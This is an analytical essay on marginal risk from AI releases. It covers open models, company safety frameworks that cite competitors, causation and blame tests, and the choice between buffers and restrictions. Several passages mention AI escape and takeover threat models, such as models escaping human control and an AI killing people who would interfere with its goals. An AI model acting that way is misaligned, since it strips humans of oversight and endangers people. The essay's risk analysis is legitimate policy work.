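The result depends heavily on the width of the range, and the system's survival so far doesn't show where the range ends. Critics of AI may be tempted to assume a narrow range, and AI companies a wide one. Stress tests and measurements of spare capacity are better guides than either side's guess.

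The example also assumes that the system is under its record stress now. If stress had since fallen to 70, AI would raise it only to 72, which the system has already survived. That is reassuring only if the system has not weakened since. AI that lowered the breaking point by 2 units by removing a buffer would be as dangerous as AI that added 2 units of stress.

### The dispute over open models

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through an argument about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Many people feared that criminals would misuse them, since a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once it is on other people's computers. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) replied that the critical question was marginal risk, or how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models or older technology. It found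 little evidence either way.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. An analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that four had no evidence that open models added to the risk, though this didn't mean the studies were wrong.

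Marginal risk varies by threat. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little risk. But open models made it much easier to create fake sexual images of specific people, and there were already real victims. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police. In that case, the harm from each additional image depends on how busy investigators already are, so marginal risk is higher in a fragile system.

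Later work applies the same subtraction to AI as a whole. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack twice, first assuming that nobody benefits from AI and then that every attacker makes full use of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases its starting estimates on past incidents and expert advice, but notes that loss of control over AI has no comparable baseline. Without AI, the chance of an AI takeover is zero, so for a new hazard like this, the marginal risk of AI as a whole is the entire risk.

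### What companies compare their models with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Because that baseline is fixed, help that people could already get from an earlier chatbot still counts. Microsoft's framework compares a model with the tools available now, including open models, so the same help might not count.

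Some companies compare their precautions with their rivals'. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer to competitors' models. Anthropic's May 2025 policy said that if a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might relax its own, because the increase in risk attributable to it would be small. OpenAI had a similar clause with more conditions. The company would have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

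These policies are changing. Anthropic now promises to assess overall as well as marginal risk in a report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

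The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI departs from a purely marginal approach, which would only compare a model's risks with those of its rivals. The code has companies decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to company frameworks, quotes a revised xAI text that applies this test to each risk and to the overall risk.

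Williams and colleagues say the code still seems to let companies compare a model with open models when deciding how well to protect it from theft. This makes sense, since thieves gain little by stealing a model that is no better than one they can download. It is less clear whether companies can use the same argument to weaken safeguards against harmful behaviour.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the code and a Californian law. It covers models that could "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. This wording can include a model that is only one of several causes, but the harm has to come from a single incident, which would exclude much of the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes. The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap by focusing on the most advanced models, a weakness that Hacker and colleagues criticise.

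### Ten small releases

Suppose a regulator forbids any release that adds more than 3 units of stress to the system in the example. Ten releases that each add 2 units would all be allowed, even though together they add 20.

| Release | Stress added, compared with models already released | Stress added, compared with no AI | Chance that the system has broken by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
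| 2 | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 80% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 100% |

Together, the releases use up the whole margin. If the regulator compared each one with a world without AI, the total would exceed 3 at the second release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about this problem and finds that developers don't consistently say which comparison they use.

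A run of safe releases can make the problem worse. If the system has survived eight releases, four-fifths of the range is used up, and the ninth has a 50% chance of breaking the system. The company may still cite the first eight as evidence that the ninth is safe too.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the precautions for an open model on how it compares with the best closed models. Those well below the frontier would need only light checks. This would avoid wasting effort on harmless models, but because the frontier keeps moving, a model that would have faced the strictest checks two years ago could now get the lightest ones, even if the system it affects is no stronger. The framework acknowledges that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm a model may do later.

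Comparing each AI release with a world without AI can overstate how much risk blocking that release would avoid. If ten releases together add 20 units of risk, this comparison would attribute all 20 to the tenth, even if blocking it would avoid only 2. A regulator needs the total to know when to act, and the increase from each model to know what blocking it would achieve.

### Limits on the total

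The regulator could instead cap the total from all AI at 5 units. Two releases would fit under the cap, and the chance of failure would not rise above 20%. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much the data, hardware and model in an AI system may each contribute to its risk. Applying a budget to the whole industry would be harder, because someone would have to divide it among competitors who all want the largest share.

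Other industries have absolute limits, but the risks these allow can add up too. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* cites the US nuclear regulator's benchmark that a reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. If a hundred independent reactors were all at that limit, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1% a year, or 33% over 40 years. The limit for each reactor therefore has to account for the number of reactors.

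European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so a company can't use a careless competitor to justify its own carelessness. The rule still wouldn't cap total risk if the number of trains kept growing.

The practical objection to a cap is that nobody can measure the total risk from AI well. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk were lacking. Companies can measure a difference more easily, as in the biology trial. A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's 2021 tools is a reasonable compromise. Companies would still be measuring a difference, but earlier increases would still count after new releases.

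### When a rival's model is no excuse

A competitor's dangerous model reduces the marginal risk of another one only if the two are substitutes. Someone who can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model may gain nothing from a second. Williams and colleagues point out that substitution requires the attacker to know about the first model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold because two models can have complementary strengths.

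Harm from accidents adds up across AI systems. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional people. The risk of losing control may also add up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so the second model adds almost as much risk as the first.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, compares AI developers to laboratories that do dangerous virus research, and objects that the concept of marginal risk gives developers an excuse to keep taking unacceptable risks. By the arithmetic above, the excuse often fails even if marginal risk is the right measure. A laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic adds nearly a percentage point to the total monthly risk, whether or not another laboratory is equally careless.

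The excuse that a single developer adds little risk is mathematically stronger when the total risk is already very high. One commenter on the post suggests that because there are only three to ten leading AI developers, the marginal risk from each should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another replies with an example in which three developers create a total risk of 89.28%, but the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. Its marginal risk is 31 times smaller than the total because the other two would probably cause a disaster anyway. All three developers could use this excuse even though together they make disaster likely.

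Companies that relax safeguards in response to rivals can also turn a small difference into a larger one. If the least careful company sets the standard, others may rush to match it, or each may loosen its safeguards by a small amount that looks harmless by itself. Williams and colleagues say that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of this kind of "risk creep".

### Causing a failure or hastening it

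In the example so far, only AI adds to the stress. Suppose other pressures, such as rising debt, add 5 units a year. The system will then fail within four years with or without AI. AI's 2 units equal what the other pressures add in 2/5 of a year, so they bring the failure forward by about five months, or less if the system is so close to its breaking point that it fails as soon as AI arrives.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how long the system would otherwise have lasted. If it provides $5 billion of benefits a year, losing it five months early costs about $2 billion, while losing it 20 years early costs $100 billion.

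The other pressures might also ease before they break the system. Suppose they stop after two years, when they have added 10 units of stress. Stress then peaks at 90 without AI and at 92 with it.

| Breaking point | Chance | Without AI | With AI | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 90 | 50% | Fails | Fails up to five months sooner | Hastens the failure |
| 90 to 92 | 10% | Survives | Fails | Causes the failure |
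| 92 to 100 | 40% | Survives | Survives | None |

The system now fails 60% of the time, up from 50% without AI. AI is not to blame for five out of six of these failures, since they would have happened anyway. But that is not a reason to dismiss AI, because it still adds a 10-percentage-point risk of losing a system that would have survived.

A timely repair can prevent a failure, just as easing pressures can. If a bank needs a year to raise more capital, a failure that AI brings forward by five months may happen before the bank has raised it. AI may have hastened the discovery of the old weakness in PHP, because somebody else could eventually have shown how to exploit it. In private credit, AI might cause some defaults rather than hasten them, if interest rates would otherwise have fallen before the borrowers ran out of money.

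### When two companies push at once

Suppose two AI companies each add 2 units of stress to a system already at 80, and the breaking point turns out to be 81. Stress rises to 84, and the system fails. The counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test, asks whether the failure would have happened without a particular contribution. Without company A, stress would still have reached 82, so A made no difference. The same is true of company B. Neither company caused the failure under this test, although the system would have survived if neither had released its model.

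Meta's 2025 framework has a similar weakness. Under it, a model reaches the critical threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that particular model. Two equally dangerous models could therefore both stay below the threshold, because the scenario could occur with either one.

The counterfactual test works better before the breaking point is known. With both companies' models, the chance of failure is 20%, and with only one it is 10%. Each company therefore adds 10 percentage points. But in half of the failures, the breaking point will turn out to be below 82, and each company can truthfully say that the failure would have happened without its model. This is a good reason to agree on who is responsible for what before anything breaks.

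Williams and colleagues give a similar example from law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can argue that exposure at the other four would have caused the cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, developed a test that helps to explain why. A contribution is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Any two of the five mines form a sufficient set, and both are needed, so all five are causes. In the AI example, the 80 units of existing stress are sufficient with company A's 2 units but not without them, so A's contribution is a cause. The same is true of B's.

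This test gives only a yes or no answer, so a company that added 15 units would count as a cause just as one that added 2 would. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, can divide responsibility into shares. If contributions arrive one at a time, a contributor's share is the proportion of all possible orders in which its contribution breaks the system.

| Contributor | Would removing it alone have prevented the failure? | Necessary element of a sufficient set? | Shapley share |
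|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stresses (80 units) | Yes | Yes | 4/6 |
| Company A (2 units) | No | Yes | 1/6 |
| Company B (2 units) | No | Yes | 1/6 |

Company A breaks the system in only one of the six possible orders, when it arrives after the existing stresses and before company B. Unlike the results of the counterfactual test, the shares always add up to the whole. In the LessWrong commenter's example, an equal split would assign each developer almost 30 percentage points of risk instead of 2.88.

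Shapley shares look more objective than they are, because they depend on how the contributors are grouped. If we count the existing stress as 40 separate sources of 2 units each, there are 42 equal contributors, and company A's share falls from 17% to 2.4%, even though nothing about the company or the failure has changed. A company that wanted to look less responsible would therefore have a reason to list the other causes separately.

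### Contributions too small to notice

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about buying meat. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is ordered. Similarly, only one of the ten AI releases will break the system, but each has a 10% chance of being that one, so no release's expected contribution is negligible.

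Mark Budolfson replies that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw some meat away and suppliers absorb small changes in demand, so the expected effect of one purchase may be much less than one chicken. Such a supply chain is like the system with a breaking point anywhere up to 1,000, or the one whose stress has fallen well below its record. Kagan and Budolfson disagree partly about facts, and for AI the relevant facts are the systems' margins, which few people have measured. By the same reasoning, a contribution near a threshold can have far more than the average effect.

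Some harms may have no sharp breaking point. There might be no single misleading article that destroys trust in the news, however many are published. Kagan argues that even in such cases, some contribution must make a noticeable difference. Julia Nefsky disputes this. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. On her view, the act must take place while the outcome could still fail to happen, with too few such acts being part of the reason. An AI company could thus share responsibility for a loss of trust if its model contributed while the loss was still avoidable, even if nobody could point to a difference the model made.

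This is plausible, but it leaves open how much the company should sacrifice to avoid contributing. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes everyday uses of AI in which harm builds up without a single clear event. In such cases, it may also be hard to tell whether the outcome is still avoidable.

### Blame and prevention

The test of a necessary element in a sufficient set is a good starting point for assigning blame, because it prevents companies from using one another as an excuse. Shapley shares can then help divide the cost, if everyone agrees beforehand how to group the causes. Blame should also depend on what each company knew and what precautions it took. A company that adds 2 units after a warning that the margin is thin deserves more blame than one that had good reason to think the breaking point was far away.

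For prevention, the counterfactual test is better because it measures how much the risk would fall after a particular change. Shapley shares can mislead here. When the breaking point is 81, company A's share is a sixth, but stopping A alone wouldn't prevent the failure, while stopping both companies would. A regulator with power over both should ask what would happen without all 4 units, even if each company considers only its own 2. It should also ask how easily some of the other 80 units could be removed, since the party most to blame isn't always the one whose contribution is easiest to reduce.

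## Threat models and priorities for marginal cases

A threat model usually follows the AI and the person using it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff, gets into an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign government.

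The later steps depend on the system as well as on the AI. Suppose two hospitals each have a 20% chance per year of an AI-assisted attack, and half of such attacks shut down the hospital's computers. At the first hospital, staff can work on paper for a week, so perhaps one shutdown in twenty leads to deaths, and the yearly risk of a deadly attack is 0.5%. At the second, nobody remembers how to work on paper. If half of the shutdowns there lead to deaths, the risk is 5%. A threat model that described only the AI would miss this difference.

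### Adding the state of the system

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a country's background weaknesses, its capacity to cope with a shock and its longer-term efforts to adapt, as well as the abilities of AI models. For cyberattacks, the indicators could include how heavily the country relies on digital services, how quickly people install software fixes and how many security specialists are in training.

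A trial of the method on Australia found several gaps, such as weak stockpiling for health emergencies. It could not establish whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined what "enough" would be. The trial also found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. The method can therefore identify weak spots, but it can't yet measure how close a country is to a threshold.

The system's condition matters for decisive risk too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a future "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of human control. A catalyst then sets off the loss, which could be an AI pursuing the wrong goals or just an ordinary malfunction. How much access people have already given AI is therefore part of the threat model, just as a bank's debts are.

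A threat model for a fragile system needs five entries beyond the usual path to harm: the system's buffers, the other stresses on it, AI's role, how failure would spread, and the chance of recovery. The table gives these entries for PHP, where AI's role is unusually well documented.

| Entry | PHP's security in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Failure to avoid | Attackers break into a large share of sites before the owners install a fix, or the backlog of serious flaws grows for several quarters |
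| Buffers | A small security team with AI tools for checking reports; large hosts that can update many sites at once; companies that filter out attacks. The team's spare capacity is unknown |
| Other stresses | More bug reports but about the same number of contributors; over half of surveyed servers reporting a version with no fix; difficult decisions that need consensus |
| AI's role | Stress, from extra reports; trigger, from audits that proved an old weakness was dangerous; relief, from faster checking |
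| How failure would spread | Mainly through shared software, since about 70% of websites use PHP; also through hurried updates that cause outages |
| Chance of recovery | Good for websites, which work again after repairs; poor for stolen data; slow if experienced maintainers leave |

With these entries, the table points to remedies beyond the obvious one of keeping powerful models away from attackers. Replacing old software would protect servers whose flaws are already public from attackers with or without AI, while restricting new models would do little for those servers. The table also shows that the team's spare capacity is the next thing to measure.

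Threat models can easily leave out recovery, which determines whether damage is temporary or permanent. Arnscheidt and colleagues consider the extreme case, which they admit is speculative, in which survivors of a global collapse try to rebuild industry. Most of the easily accessible fossil fuels would be gone, although people could salvage metal from ruined cities. None of the five cases is nearly that severe.

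### A buffer or a restriction?

A hypothetical system is now under 80 units of stress, and its breaking point is equally likely to lie anywhere from 80 to 100 units. If AI adds 2 units this year and other causes add 5, stress will reach 87, so the risk of failure is 35%.

A regulator can afford one of two equally expensive measures. It can halve the stress that AI adds or raise the breaking point by 3 units, for example by paying for more staff. The table also shows what happens if the forecast of the stress from AI is wrong.

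| Stress AI adds | Risk with no measure | Risk if AI's addition is halved | Risk if the breaking point rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 (the forecast) | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| 6 | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 60% |

The buffer is clearly better under the forecast. Removing all of AI's contribution would still leave a 25% risk, because the other causes would remain. The buffer also helps if AI adds nothing. Restricting AI is better only if AI would add more than 6 units.

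These results assume equal costs. Each unit of reduced stress or increased breaking point lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. The buffer lowers the forecast risk more because it provides three units, while halving AI's addition provides one. Halving AI's addition would be better value if it cost less than a third as much as the buffer.

The comparison also covers only one system. If the same AI strained five equally fragile systems, halving what it adds would lower the risk by 5 percentage points in each, while the buffer would lower the risk by 15 points in only one. This is a strong argument for acting on the AI itself when its effects are broad. But restrictions can block useful work, which the table leaves out.

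A buffer may also lead people to take more risks. If a bank with more capital makes riskier loans that add 3 units of stress, the buffer's benefit disappears.

A buffer also runs out eventually if the pressure continues. If the same stresses arrive every year, building a buffer once or halving AI's addition every year still leaves a 90% chance that the system fails by the end of the third year, and it is certain to fail by the end of the fourth. Neither measure reduces the 5 units a year from other causes, which are most of the problem.

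### Restricting models and adapting to them

Bernardi and colleagues make a similar distinction between changing which AI capabilities people develop and release, and adapting society to the capabilities that exist. Climate policy has long combined both kinds of response, by cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

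Adaptation can discourage a harmful use of AI, stop it from succeeding or limit the damage afterwards. To protect an election, for instance, platforms could require people to prove they are human before opening an account, and news outlets could attach records of where a video came from. If manipulation succeeds anyway, a government could investigate openly and, in an extreme case, rerun the vote. But annulling a vote can reduce the trust it is meant to protect, as it did in Romania.

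The main argument for adaptation is that restrictions get harder to maintain. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling that fast, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. Governments can monitor a handful of large developers far more easily than everyone who has $1 million. People can also remove the safeguards from models they download.

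Delay can still be valuable if someone uses the time. With staged release, a company gives a model to a few users first, so that others can prepare. The ten weeks of secrecy before the PHP fixes served the same purpose. In the numerical example, postponing AI's 2 units of stress by a year lowers this year's risk to 25%, but the stress still arrives next year. The delay helps much more if the regulator uses that year to raise the breaking point.

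Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harm was widely understood. They expect the pace of AI to make adaptation particularly difficult.

### Who pays for resilience

Governments have put little money into this so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions up to £4 million from the UK AI Security Institute, along with funding from Anthropic and OpenAI. These sums are small compared with investment in AI itself.

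The OpenAI Foundation probably has the largest programme. When Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* set out its plans, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It also expects to invest $25 billion in resilience and medical research combined in the years ahead. Some of the planned work would build buffers directly, for example by cleaning indoor air to protect against epidemics and improving cyber defences for organisations that can't afford their own. But the programme also covers the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money will go to buffers.

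In August, OpenAI announced grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The recipients include the American Enterprise Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (Chalfant, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, 2026). Think tanks can work out which buffers a country needs, such as nurses and software maintainers, but the money for those buffers will have to come from elsewhere.

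Resilience is underfunded partly because it benefits almost everyone a little, so no single organisation has enough reason to pay for it. A government could charge those who add the stress. If the company behind AI's 2 units of stress paid to raise the breaking point by 2 units, the risk would return to 25%, the same as without its product.

Such a charge would require a way to measure each company's effect. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) makes a start by adapting Gandhi and colleagues' method to companies that deploy AI agents. A company makes society more vulnerable when essential services come to depend on its product, and less vulnerable when it gives customers good tools for spotting and handling failures. The paper tests the method on Microsoft's public documents. Documents are better evidence of a company's policies than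 of what happens when its product fails, so a regulator would also need records of real incidents.

Simons and colleagues also discuss the objection that talk of resilience makes technology seem inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust. They note that technology companies have used the term "resilience" to promote their philanthropy and to oppose regulation. A company deserves credit for the buffers its grants fund, but those grants are not evidence that its products need fewer limits.

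### Several layers of defence

Choosing between a restriction and a buffer is often unnecessary. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive and recover if it does. The chance of extinction from a particular danger is:

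p = c × g × e

The chance p that a danger leads to extinction is the product of three chances: c, that it causes a catastrophe; g, that the catastrophe becomes global; and e, that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any of the three halves p, so money should go to whichever is cheapest to halve next. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% and hard to change, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, and securing food supplies, which lowers e.

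A large budget usually works best when it is spread across the layers, because the easiest improvements to each layer come first. Suppose the first $10 million spent on a layer halves the chance of a danger getting through it, the next $10 million cuts the remainder by a quarter, and the next by an eighth. Spending $30 million on one layer leaves 33% of the original risk, while spending $10 million on each of the three layers leaves 12.5%.

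The formula covers only extinction. Someone who also wants to prevent smaller disasters should put more into the early layers, because they are used more often and save lives that the last layer comes too late to save.

A problem that weakens every layer of defence can increase the overall risk much more than the risk of any one layer failing. If a danger must get through three layers to cause extinction, and has a 10% chance of getting through each, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. If political conflict that kills nobody itself raises each of those chances to 20%, the chance of extinction rises eightfold, to 0.8%.

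Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the deadliest accident in aviation history to illustrate how one event can disable the defences against another. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to a second. Congestion there kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and two collided on the runway. AI could do similar damage by keeping the people who handle emergencies busy. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it is better to reduce such underlying weaknesses or to work on specific dangers.

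### The case against spreading attention

People who think an AI takeover is the greatest danger have reason to object to all this. Money and skilled researchers are limited, and raising bank capital does nothing to make an AI system obey its developers. AI also now contributes at least a little to almost every social problem. If housing costs, loneliness and bad loans all count as AI risks, the label no longer helps anyone set priorities.

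Stix and colleagues have a related worry about "crying wolf". If people use "loss of control" for minor failures, officials may come to dismiss the whole idea as speculation. Stix and colleagues suggest classifying events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A small failure that is easy to contain would be a "deviation", and only human extinction would count as "strict" loss of control. People who argue that marginal cases matter could likewise say plainly when a case is harmful but not catastrophic.

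The opposing argument is that marginal cases are closer, are backed by better evidence, and can weaken the response to everything else, including a takeover. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team expected safety to depend mainly on making AI follow human intentions, but that the foundation now considers this "only one part of the puzzle". The change is notable, although an AI developer also benefits when other people take on some of the work.

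Another reason to begin with present harms is that institutions get better at handling disruptions through practice, and they get few chances to practise. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from many countries, therefore recommends managing today's AI harms, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, partly to learn how before greater risks arrive. Some lessons, like how to coordinate several agencies in an emergency, should carry over. But clearing a backlog of software flaws teaches much less about recognising an AI system that is hiding its intentions.

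The claim that there is better evidence for AI tipping fragile systems than for AI takeover is only partly right. There is good evidence that AI puts pressure on some fragile systems, but very little that this pressure leads to lasting collapse, since no system has clearly tipped. The evidence for takeover is also indirect, so neither side can settle the matter by citing what has happened so far.

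A rough calculation shows how much the choice between programmes depends on guesswork. A programme that cut the yearly chance of an epidemic killing 1.4 million people by a tenth of a percentage point would save an average of 1,400 lives a year. If the same money cut the chance of an AI takeover that killed all eight billion people by one in a million, it would save an average of 8,000 lives, but only 800 if it cut the chance by one in ten million. Nobody can measure a takeover programme's effect precisely enough to tell these two cases apart. Counting future generations would greatly strengthen the case for preventing extinction, but it would also strengthen the case for work on fragile systems if their collapse could make extinction more likely.

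Part of the dispute is about who should pay for which work. Central banks already have the staff and the legal duty to protect the financial system, while few organisations outside AI companies can test whether an advanced model is deceiving its developers. A charity that funds AI safety can therefore leave private credit to the central banks and still consider it important.

Some measures reduce the risk from both ordinary faults and hostile AI systems. Stix and colleagues, for example, recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. A hospital that follows this advice limits the damage either could cause.

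### When buffers fail

An adversary can look for the part of a system that nobody has strengthened. If ten water companies are equally likely to suffer an accident, a government that makes nine of them perfectly safe cuts the risk from accidents by 90%. But an attacker who can find the tenth company is just as dangerous as before.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the most extreme version "agency risk", in which someone deliberately tries to reach every survivor and can anticipate their plans. Their example is an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Against such an opponent, a stockpile in a known place may become another target. *Singapore Consensus 2026* warns that adversaries can get around most methods of tracking AI systems and their use. It still recommends these methods, comparing them to fingerprints, which remain useful even though criminals can avoid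 leaving them.

Buffers work better against an adversary when they don't depend on guessing the attack. A hospital that can treat patients without computers is safer whether the cause is a foreign government, an AI system or a faulty update. Even this kind of buffer fails if the emergency disables it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

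Larger buffers would do little against a very capable AI, so they are a poor reason to relax controls on the most capable models.

### Deciding which cases come first

A marginal case deserves priority when it meets four conditions:

1. Measurements taken before any failure show that the buffer is small compared with the shocks the system is likely to face.
2. Failure would be hard to reverse, or would weaken the defences against other dangers.
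3. The proposed measure would prevent more expected harm per dollar than the best alternative, including work on takeover.
4. Nobody with the duty and the means to fix the problem is already doing so.

AI's share of the cause matters more for choosing a remedy than for setting priorities. If AI supplies most of the stress, or strains many systems at once, acting on the AI is likely to be a better use of resources. If it supplies a small part of the stress on one system, repairing that system is usually better.

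Neglected servers are a strong candidate for priority because so many have known flaws and nobody to fix them, but we lack an estimate of how much harm each dollar spent on replacing them would prevent. Disease monitoring is also a strong candidate where governments have cut it back.

A brief share-price crash ranks lower because prices can recover within the hour and regulators are already responsible for preventing one. Fake recordings before a close election don't meet the first condition, since nobody knows how to measure an electorate's buffer. Election officials can still prepare to correct a false report quickly, because doing so costs too little to take much money from the other cases.
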